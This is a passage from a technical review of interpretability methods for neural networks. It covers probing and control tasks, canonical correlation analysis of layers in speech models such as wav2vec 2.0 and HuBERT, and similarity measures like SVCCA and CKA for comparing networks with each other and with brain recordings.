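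They also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type, while converting the weights into patterns gave at least 0.96. All the classifiers had large weights in an area where only the distractor was active. Those weights were stable across the data sets, so they would have passed a significance test.

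When properties are correlated, the pattern for one property describes how activations usually change with it, including changes due to its correlates. If the signal and the nuisance in the two-unit example have a correlation of 0.5, the weights that read the signal are still (1, −1), but the pattern becomes (2.5, 1.5). Moving one step along it raises the signal by 1 and the nuisance by 1.5, because the nuisance rises by 1.5 on average when the signal rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues add that data analysis cannot show whether such a correlation comes from the way the brain works or from the design of the experiment.

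Whether to use weights or patterns depends on the purpose. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function needs the pattern, because it shows where that function's signal is. Decoding a paralysed patient's intentions requires the weights.

### The objection from information

A more general objection applies even when the labels are perfect and no second cause is present. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

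I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. They then prove that the representations of a sentence in BERT contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence itself.

BERT computes its representations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences have the same representations, we could recover the sentence from them, so they contain just as much. The argument does not depend on anything BERT has learned, so it applies equally to an untrained network, as long as different inputs produce different activations.

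In the birth-year example, the name "Karl Popper" is enough to look up his birth year, 1902. Any layer that keeps people's names distinct therefore contains their birth years in this sense, and a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data could learn the lookup table. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would tell us about language, not the network. They see no difference between a probe that finds structure in a representation and one that learns the task, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

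The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily a property can be extracted. Heinzerling and Inui accept the objection and defend their PLS results this way. Pimentel and colleagues also consider ease of extraction the right goal, but point out that it has no agreed measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A property that takes a complicated probe or many examples to learn has a longer description, even if the final accuracy is high.

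Under the simpler standard of RRR, CCA and PLS, a property is easy to extract if a few weighted sums predict it. One reason to use this standard is that the next layer of a network also starts by taking weighted sums. But "a few" has to be judged against the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. Heinzerling and Inui note that if a model's activations vary in only about 10 dimensions, those dimensions unavoidably contain everything the model encodes about latitude.

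Requiring linearity doesn't fully answer the objection either. RRR and CCA are invariant to invertible linear transformations of the activations. If we multiplied a network's input vectors by a random square matrix, which is almost certainly invertible, both methods would predict every property exactly as well as they do from the original inputs. Real layers are not linear, but this shows why a good linear fit need not come from training. To attribute the fit to training, a researcher has to compare it with the fit from simpler representations.

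### Untrained networks and input embeddings

The most direct comparison is with a network that has the same architecture but random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) made this comparison for a network that generates candidate drug molecules. Linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. For every property, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's, and it was slightly higher for molecular size and weight. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed it, but the probes did not detect what it had learned.

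*Inside the Loop* (2026) found the opposite in transformers trained to follow a chain of links through a permutation. Probe accuracy on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance at every position and layer tested, so the accuracy on trained models came from their learned weights. The difference between the two studies makes sense, because a molecule's size is easy to compute from a description of its atoms, and random layers can pass that description on. Finding the end of a chain requires several steps that random weights are unlikely to perform.

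*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test by fitting the same probes to 100 randomly reinitialised networks. With unlimited data, even a trivial relation passes a permutation test, because the held-out R² for shuffled labels approaches zero. The randomised networks receive the same inputs and labels as the trained one, so they provide a higher baseline that remains as the data grows.

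One of its examples uses Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A language model starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its input embedding. When these embeddings passed through randomised layers, linear probes reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer, but the embeddings gave a better fit. A trained layer could therefore beat the randomised one just by preserving what the embeddings contained, so the researcher should also compare each layer with the embeddings.

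Newer models show the same effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in versions of them with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B scored about 0.6, while the trained versions scored 0.80 and 0.76. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that the random layers preserve.

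If a researcher trains part of the network along with the probe, the randomly initialized version needs the same training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models represent who did what to whom, trains the token embeddings and output weights in both versions. The versions differ only in the remaining layers, which have pre-trained weights in one and random weights in the other. The paper calls a property "emergent" if the pre-trained version does better, and treats emergence as a stronger claim than decodability.

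Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of its context. The difference between their results estimates how much the context adds to knowing the word. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, a difference of only 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in five of the 11 languages tested.

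For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better than fastText in all 11 languages, by up to 12%. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its representations also identify the word. The negative differences for parts of speech therefore show that the probes failed to extract some of the information. These differences are evidence about ease of extraction, although the study set out to measure information.

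### Control tasks

Another baseline keeps the trained network and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, as Hernandez and Andreas did for ELMo and BERT. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe that has learned the tag of "dog" in one sentence can use it in another. Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence would leave nothing to learn. With the fixed tags, a probe can predict the labels on held-out text, but only by identifying words and memorising their tags.

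Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

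The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of whether ELMo organises words by part of speech. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10, as RRR could, barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags but made memorisation harder. Even so, 64% accuracy on arbitrary tags is high, and a low rank does not prevent a probe from using word identity.

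Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a word's part of speech partly requires it. The control task also removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, so a lookup table solves it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels. Its method, which prompts the model instead of fitting a classifier to its activations, reached 74% accuracy on these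 labels and so appeared less selective than other probes, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer.

A probe can be highly selective because it relies on a correlate of the target property, so high selectivity does not show that the subspace is specific to that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a probe that predicts birth years from how old-fashioned a first name is would also do much better on real years than on arbitrary years assigned to each name. Heinzerling and Inui fitted PLS to shuffled labels and to random representations and found no predictive subspace in either case. These controls rule out a chance fit,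 but the name-based probe would pass them.

If the researcher suspects a particular correlate, a control can target it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the relation between position and success but removed any other. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels. The average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probes were therefore using information other than position, though this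 control cannot identify what information.

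## What has canonical correlation shown about the layers of speech models?

Since 2021, researchers have used CCA to relate the layers of speech models to labelled properties of recordings, such as which sound or word a person is saying. Most of these models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts. Training hides short stretches of audio, and the model learns to predict something about them from the rest.

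Two of the most widely used models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, have the same basic structure. Convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a sequence of frames, each covering about 25 milliseconds. Then 12 or 24 transformer layers add information from the whole recording to each frame. CCA gives each layer a score for each property, and a property's scores from the first layer to the last form a layer profile.

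### How a layer gets its score

Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, a doctoral thesis covering 15 models, describes the procedure as follows.

1. Run the model on transcribed recordings, and use alignment software to find where each word and each phone (a single speech sound) begins and ends.
2. Average the layer's activations over each segment. For a word, use all its frames. For a phone, use only the middle third, because neighbouring sounds affect the edges.
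3. Build a table of targets with one row per segment.
4. Fit CCA with a small ridge penalty on eight tenths of the segments, choose the penalties on another tenth, and compute the correlations on the last tenth.
5. Combine the correlations into one score by projection weighting, an average that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the data.

Pasad repeats this for three splits of each of three samples and reports the average of the nine scores.

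| Target | Columns | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in each frequency band (mel filter bank) | 80 | 180,000 frames |
| Phone identity | 39 | 7,000 phones |
| Word identity | 500 | 7,000 words |
| Part of speech | 45 | 314,000 words |
| Category of meaning | 41 | 167,000 words |

Phone and word labels are one-hot, so each row has a 1 in the column for its label and 0 everywhere else. The last two targets, from *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023), are proportions from labelled text. The row for "light", for example, is 0.52 noun, 0.41 adjective, 0.05 proper noun and 0.02 verb.

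### From sound to word and back

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) published the first of these studies, *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, on wav2vec 2.0. They used CCA to compare its layers with acoustic features, pronunciation and word meaning, and mutual information to compare them with phone and word labels. The early layers were closest to the acoustic features. Phone information peaked next, followed by word identity and then word meaning, though the peaks overlapped. In the 12-layer model, phone information was highest around layers 6 and 7, and the correlation with GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text, was highest at layers 7 and 8.

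After these peaks the order reversed, and the later layers became more similar to the output of the convolutional layers again. This makes sense because wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking out the right target for each hidden stretch from a set of distractors, and the targets are derived from that convolutional output.

These CCA scores were too high because they came from the same data as the fits. The GloVe comparison used about 4,800 word segments and 768 units, and without a penalty, the squared canonical correlations between unrelated tables of that size average about 0.16. But every transformer layer has the same number of units, so the inflation should be similar across layers and affect the overall level of the scores more than their pattern from layer to layer. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) switched to held-out scores in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*,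 and the trends remained similar.

### What the model learns to predict

The 2022 study compared 11 models. In those that learn to recover the convolutional output, such as wav2vec 2.0, phone and word scores peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the final layers. HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels derived from a middle layer of an earlier version of itself, and its phone and word scores stayed high in later layers. In a randomly initialised model, the transformer layers hardly differed from their input, so the architecture alone does not produce these patterns.

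However, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in more than one way. HuBERT is trained to choose the right label from all the labels, without sampled distractors, and its training proceeds in rounds. The first round uses clusters of acoustic features as labels, and each later round trains a new model using clusters of the previous model's activations as labels.

In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the effects of training objective and iterative refinement by training HuBERT with each objective for one round and for two. They followed Pasad and colleagues' procedure, including averaging over nine fits, and added speaker identity as a target, using one averaged row of activations per utterance.

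The objective made little difference. The first-round models resembled wav2vec 2.0, with word scores that peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and then fell almost to their starting level. The second-round models' word scores peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Speaker identity scores, by contrast, were highest in the final layers after one round but dropped clearly there after two.

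A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still resembled the first-round models, so more training does not explain the change. The second round also used 500 clusters instead of 100, which could have contributed to the difference. A third round kept 500 clusters, and the word score rose again while the speaker score in the final layers fell further. This supports refinement as the cause, although the third round also took its clusters from a different layer.

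Huo and Dunbar tested only the 12-layer versions, and their result for speakers may not extend to larger models. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 models and found that the larger ones recovered speaker information in their deep layers.

Two other controlled comparisons also point to the training targets. Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, studied a variant of HuBERT whose middle layers process speech at a lower time resolution and which has an additional prediction task in the middle of the network. Either difference could explain why the variant's word score has an extra peak near the middle. The peak remained when the resolution was constant and disappeared when the extra task was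 absent.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, studied a model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters. In the training targets, they kept the most likely cluster but shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other clusters. Linear probes then identified phones less accurately in all three training runs, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. The effect is small, but it shows that details of the targets can change how accurately a probe identifies phones.

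### One-hot labels and discriminant analysis

With one-hot labels, CCA is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), Fisher's method for finding directions that separate groups, as *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) notes. To see why, take phones as the targets. A direction v in target space assigns one number to each phone. For a given direction u in the layer, the numbers that correlate best with the scores Xu are the phones' average scores. The squared correlation is then

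B / (B + W),

where B is the variance of the scores between phones and W is their variance within phones. LDA maximises B/W. Since B/(B + W) rises whenever B/W does, both methods choose the same direction, and the same holds for later directions. A penalty on the targets would make the equivalence approximate.

The equivalence helps explain why the largest canonical correlation is a poor score for a layer. Suppose one direction in a layer separates "s" perfectly from all other phones, and the layer carries no other information about phones. The largest correlation is 1, because v can give "s" the number 1 and every other phone 0. But with 39 phones there are 38 correlations, and the other 37 are zero, so the unweighted average of all 38 is only about 0.03.

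Pasad found that the largest correlation was high at every layer for both phones and words, while averages over more directions differed clearly between layers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper* (2025) nevertheless ranks layers by their largest canonical correlation with speaker labels. If those labels are one-hot, a layer could rank highly by separating a single speaker from the rest.

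The same example shows why scores for different targets are not comparable. If the target were whether a phone is "s", the layer would score 1 instead of 0.03, although its activations are the same. Scores also depend on the amount of data per label. With 7,000 segments, there are about 180 examples of each phone but only 14 of each word, so the directions for words are harder to estimate and their held-out correlations are reduced more. A layer that scores 0.8 for phones and 0.6 for words therefore doesn't necessarily carry more information about phones than about words. The 2021 study plots several properties together, but its caption says that the curves have different scales and that readers should compare only where they peak and dip.

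A linear classifier can also do well when the average correlation is low. If the 39 phones sat at separate points around a circle, in a plane within the layer, a linear classifier could identify every phone, because each one would lie furthest out in its own direction. Yet only two canonical correlations would be high, and the average over all 38 would be about 0.05. Something like this may have happened in data2vec, another self-supervised model. Pasad found that linear classifiers identified words almost perfectly from most of its layers, but no other measure in the thesis reflected this. The thesis does not explain the discrepancy.

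### Choosing a layer for a task

Researchers can use these profiles to choose a layer for another task. In the 2022 study, Pasad and colleagues froze the weights of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and trained separate predictors on individual layers. The tasks included recognising phones, transcribing speech and classifying spoken commands by intent.

Across ten combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between a layer's word score and its performance averaged 0.90. A common alternative is to train a predictor on a weighted sum of all layers and treat the learned weights as a measure of each layer's usefulness. Those weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.66 with performance, even though they were learned for the task. For tasks that depend on meaning, the best layer was always among the three with the highest word scores, and that layer alone often performed as well as or better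 than the weighted sum of all layers.

The profiles also helped improve training. Since phone and word information is low in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues suspected that these layers were a poor starting point for speech recognition. They reset the last few layers to random weights before training the model on transcripts. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, it fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

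CCA scores do not always match performance on a task. Layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model had a respectable phone score of 0.6, but speech recognisers trained on them failed to converge. In the thesis, the small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, had similar word scores, but WavLM did much better on a test that compared averaged activations, without any training, to judge whether two recordings contained the same word. The gap narrowed when the comparison aligned the two recordings frame by frame. CCA can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the activations, whereas this test uses all of them.

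The agreement with task performance is good evidence that CCA can narrow the choice of layers, and it does so quickly. One CCA fit for word identity took about 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 85 seconds for a linear classifier. But the task predictors are probes too, so their agreement with CCA is only evidence that the information can be decoded.

### Words, sounds and meanings

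A layer could get a high word score by representing only sound. The word "cat" is a sequence of three phones, so a layer that represents the current phone and its neighbours has much of the information needed to identify the word. Testing on held-out recordings does not remove this problem, because the word has the same phone sequence in every recording.

Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested this in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* by subtracting phone information from the activations. They used ridge regression to predict each frame's activations from its phone label, then trained a linear probe to identify the word from the residuals. Before the subtraction, accuracy was somewhat above 90% in the best layers of both models, and removing single-phone information changed the overall pattern little.

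Removing sequences of three phones had a larger effect, especially for words of three to six phones. The word probe still did much better than guessing the most common word for each sequence, which is right 50.3% of the time. The removal was incomplete, since a probe could still identify phones about 28% of the time in most layers, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phone. But phone accuracy after removal was nearly constant across the middle layers while word accuracy varied, which suggests that the two probes relied on different information. These layers seem to carry word information beyond the local sounds, though this information may come from longer stretches of sound rather than from meaning.

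The scores for meaning have a similar weakness. Every occurrence of "family" has the same row in the target table, and the published procedure has no step that keeps all occurrences of a word in one split. Identifying the word is then enough to predict its row, as with Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary tags. Testing on words absent from the fit would be a stronger check.

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) finds that words that sound nearly alike have more similar representations than synonyms do, in every layer of the models tested. This result is compatible with a peak in the CCA score for meaning. Huo and Dunbar point out that such comparisons use all directions at once, which can mask information in a small subspace that CCA can still find.

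### Where a score falls, and what the model uses

Each score describes activations averaged over one phone or word, so a score may fall even if the model has kept the information. Pasad and colleagues explain in the 2021 study that the information may have spread to other frames. A layer can also raise the score without creating information about the recording, by gathering clues from the surrounding speech into the frames of one word.

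A peak in correlation at one layer also doesn't show that later layers use the information there. This matters when researchers use CCA to explain a model's decisions. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) relates the layers of WavLM to 17 acoustic features, including pitch and energy, to study fake speech detection. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) does the same for a model that assesses the speech of patients with oral and throat cancer, and proposes the most strongly correlated features as interpretable substitutes for the model in the clinic. A more direct test would be whether those features alone predict the clinical ratings.

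*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) goes beyond correlation by changing the value of one dimension in a subspace of WavLM's features, turning the altered features back into audio, and measuring properties such as pitch and loudness. This can show that a dimension affects the resulting speech. But a separate network produces the audio, so the experiment tests how that network responds to the features, not whether WavLM's later layers use them.

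## What does a high score between two networks, or a network and a brain, establish?

Brain recordings and another network's activations come without labels, so the individual directions that CCA finds are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore usually combine the correlations into one similarity score and compare it across layers, stages of training or models.

### Two ways to average the correlations

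Raghu and colleagues compare two layers with a method called SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). They describe each unit by the list of its responses to every input in a data set, and each layer by the subspace that these lists span.

1. Apply the SVD to each layer's activations and keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced tables.
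3. Average the canonical correlations.

The first step removes low-variance directions, many of which are mostly noise.

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so a column of its data table can represent either a filter across all positions or a filter at one position. To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues give each filter a column and each position in each image a row. Positions in different layers do not correspond, so to compare different layers they give each filter at each position its own column and each image a row. For a layer with 16 filters at 32 × 32 positions and a set of 1,000 images, the first method produces 16 columns and about a million rows, while the second produces 16,384 columns and 1,000 rows. With so few rows relative to columns, full CCA would find perfect correlations between unrelated layers.

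Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found a problem with the plain average. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then took the 100 directions that agreed best between an early step and the halfway point, and the 100 that agreed least. The best-agreeing directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon became uncorrelated with the layer's later activity. Morcos and colleagues regard the unstable directions as noise that the network does not need for its task.

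Their remedy was projection weighting, the weighted average behind Pasad's scores for speech models. If hᵢ is the list of scores along a layer's i-th canonical direction, rescaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the list of activations of its j-th unit, the weight of the i-th correlation is proportional to

|hᵢ · z₁| + |hᵢ · z₂| + …,

summed over all the units. Suppose two layers have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first direction has four times the weight of the second. The plain average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.74. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score, which is not true of ordinary CCA.

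### What the scores suggested about training

Raghu and colleagues used CCA to compare every layer at each stage of training with every layer at the end, in networks that sort the small CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. Apart from the very top layers, those nearest the input reached their final form first. They therefore proposed freezing the layers one after another during training, starting from the input. This saved computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new images. The accuracy result supports the finding independently of CCA, since freezing the early layers would have lowered accuracy if they had still needed to change much.

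"SVCCA: Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis for Deep Learning Dynamics and Interpretability" tested whether the directions that two networks share matter for the task. It trained two networks from different random starting points, applied SVCCA to a layer of 512 units, and restricted the layer's output to the leading directions. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen units or the most active ones took many more dimensions. Because the test changes the activations, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But both baselines were sets of single units, so they don't show whether 25 principal components would have done just as well.

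Morcos and colleagues used the weighted score to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with a fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were about equally similar within each group. In later layers, the generalising networks resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the generalising networks.

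On training images, the networks' outputs were highly similar within both groups, because every network had learned its labels almost perfectly. On test images, only the generalising networks had similar outputs. A similarity score therefore describes two systems on a particular set of inputs, and it can be very different on another set.

Wider networks were also more similar to one another, and more similar networks had higher test accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and CCA distance (one minus the score) was −0.96. Since more columns raise the chance fit, Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from every network. They also compared 200 networks trained with different learning rates and found five groups. These groups almost perfectly matched those from an earlier study, which had sorted the networks by how well they withstood the removal of units. CCA had therefore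 picked up a difference that also showed in the networks' behaviour.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA cannot give meaningful scores when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Their proof covers every measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. Suppose the matrices X and Y hold the activations of two 4,096-unit layers on the same 1,000 images, and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. Then there is an invertible matrix A with XA = Y. Multiplying by A doesn't change the score, so X and Y must get the same score when compared with any third layer, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so using every available image would not always help.

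To test the measures, they trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was in the same position. They left out the last of each network's ten layers, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They ran the same test on transformers with 12 sublayers, where guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

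| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| Linear regression, R² | 45.4% | 76.0% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% |

The last row is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form,

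CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between the two layers, which are also the starting point of PLS, but CKA involves no fitting. The difference from CCA is easiest to see in terms of principal components. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared correlations between the two layers' components with equal weights. CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variances of the two components, so small components hardly count.

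On the convolutional networks, all the CCA measures did about as badly as guessing or worse at matching layers across networks. CKA matched 99.3% of them, so the layers do correspond. Earlier studies had used CCA and similar methods to argue that intermediate layers of separately trained networks have little in common. The CKA result suggests that those methods had missed the similarity.

Kornblith and colleagues' transformer results show that the objection depends on the data. They used 75,804 tokens as inputs, and all layers had the same width. CCA did very well, and CKA beat it only at some of the points within a sublayer where they recorded activations. The table gives the figures for activations recorded directly after the attention or feed-forward operation.

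Unequal widths probably explain much of the failure on convolutional networks. If every filter at every position counts as a unit, the first layers in this test had 16,384 units and the last convolutional layers had 2,304, and the test used 50,000 images. When CCA compares a narrow layer with an unrelated wider one, the mean squared correlation is about the number of units in the wider layer divided by the number of images. That is 0.33 for a layer of 16,384 units and 0.05 for one of 2,304, so a narrow layer could easily seem closest to a wide layer at the other end of the network.

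### Width, depth and apparent convergence

Chance similarity also raises CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the squared covariances between two unrelated layers of d uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, add up to d²/(n − 1) on average for n inputs. Linear CKA for such layers is therefore about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.2 for layers of 250 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. A wider model can thus seem more similar to everything else. Even when the layers do share something, the measured CKA approaches 1 as they get wider with a fixed number of inputs, however weak the true similarity.

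Gröger and colleagues also tested plain CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA on unrelated simulated tables. The mean canonical correlation was highest when there were about as many units as inputs. It fell again for wider layers, as we would expect if the average includes extra directions, beyond the number of dimensions in the data, that have zero correlation. The projection-weighted score rose towards its maximum at about the same width and stayed there. SVCCA changed little with width because it first reduced each layer to a small, fixed number of dimensions.

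Searching for the best match inflates the score further. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with two layers each require 4 comparisons, while two models with 128 layers each require 16,384. In simulations with no relation between the models, the highest CKA was clearly larger for the deeper pair.

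The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose turns a permutation test into a new score. They shuffle one model's inputs a few hundred times, using the same order for all its layers, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any search for the best pair. If s is the original score and τ is the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

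or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Calibrating every pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result would not be enough, because the search would inflate it again. On the simulated data, the procedure brought all three CCA measures, as well as CKA, down to zero when there was no relation.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that the representations of different neural networks become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with their calibration, comparing 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. With a version of CKA that already corrects for part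 of the chance similarity, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero.

CKA is a global measure that depends on the distances among all the inputs. A local measure depends only on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. If each input's ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 inputs were unrelated in the two models, about 1% would match by chance, however wide the layers. This local measure's correlation with capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are close to one another, but not in how close they are.

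SVCCA also lost its upward trend after calibration, but that comparison covered only four vision models, all from the DINOv2 family. The paper reports no such result for plain or projection-weighted CCA. Calibration mainly removed the increase in similarity with capability, since all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance under both global and local measures.

A score can exceed a shuffled baseline even if the similarity does not come from training, so untrained networks are again a useful comparison. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image sets had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Training therefore produced at least part of the similarity.

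Recent studies of language models still use SVCCA, with various baselines. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. They matched features whose activations correlated across the two models, then applied SVCCA to the weights of the matched features. The score peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers, compared with at most 0.034 for randomly matched features. The matching clearly matters, but the random baseline doesn't include a search for correlated features. A stricter baseline would shuffle the inputs and repeat that search.

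Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, compare a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. They transform the canonical correlations and add them up instead of averaging them, so two heads whose activity spans many directions can get a high score from many modest correlations. The scores still helped Huang and colleagues choose which weights to remove, and the models kept more of their performance than under competing methods.

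### How regression became a score of brain-likeness

Neuroscientists who compare networks with brains usually fit a regression from the network's activations to recorded neurons. The best-known version is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018 and that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses and behaviour. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes the standard procedure for 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2:

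1. Show the animal each image 20 times, and average each neuron's spike counts between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the image appears.
2. Run the network on the same images and record a layer's activations.
3. Fit PLS with 25 components from the activations to the neurons, using ten-fold cross-validation.
4. Correlate the predicted with the recorded responses, neuron by neuron.

Researchers then usually divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given how much a neuron's response varies when the same image is repeated. They can estimate the ceiling by splitting the repeats into halves, correlating the average responses in the two halves, and correcting for the smaller number of repeats in each half. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) points out that a score without a ceiling does not separate the quality of the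 model from the reliability of the data. A correlation of 0.6 is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.65, but leaves a lot unexplained if the ceiling is 0.95.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) used PLS to predict recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. PLS was fitted separately to every layer of 135 networks, and each network was scored by its best layer. Networks that were better at classifying photographs in the ImageNet data set predicted these neurons worse. Choosing the best layer favours networks with many layers, as Gröger and colleagues showed for similarity scores in general.

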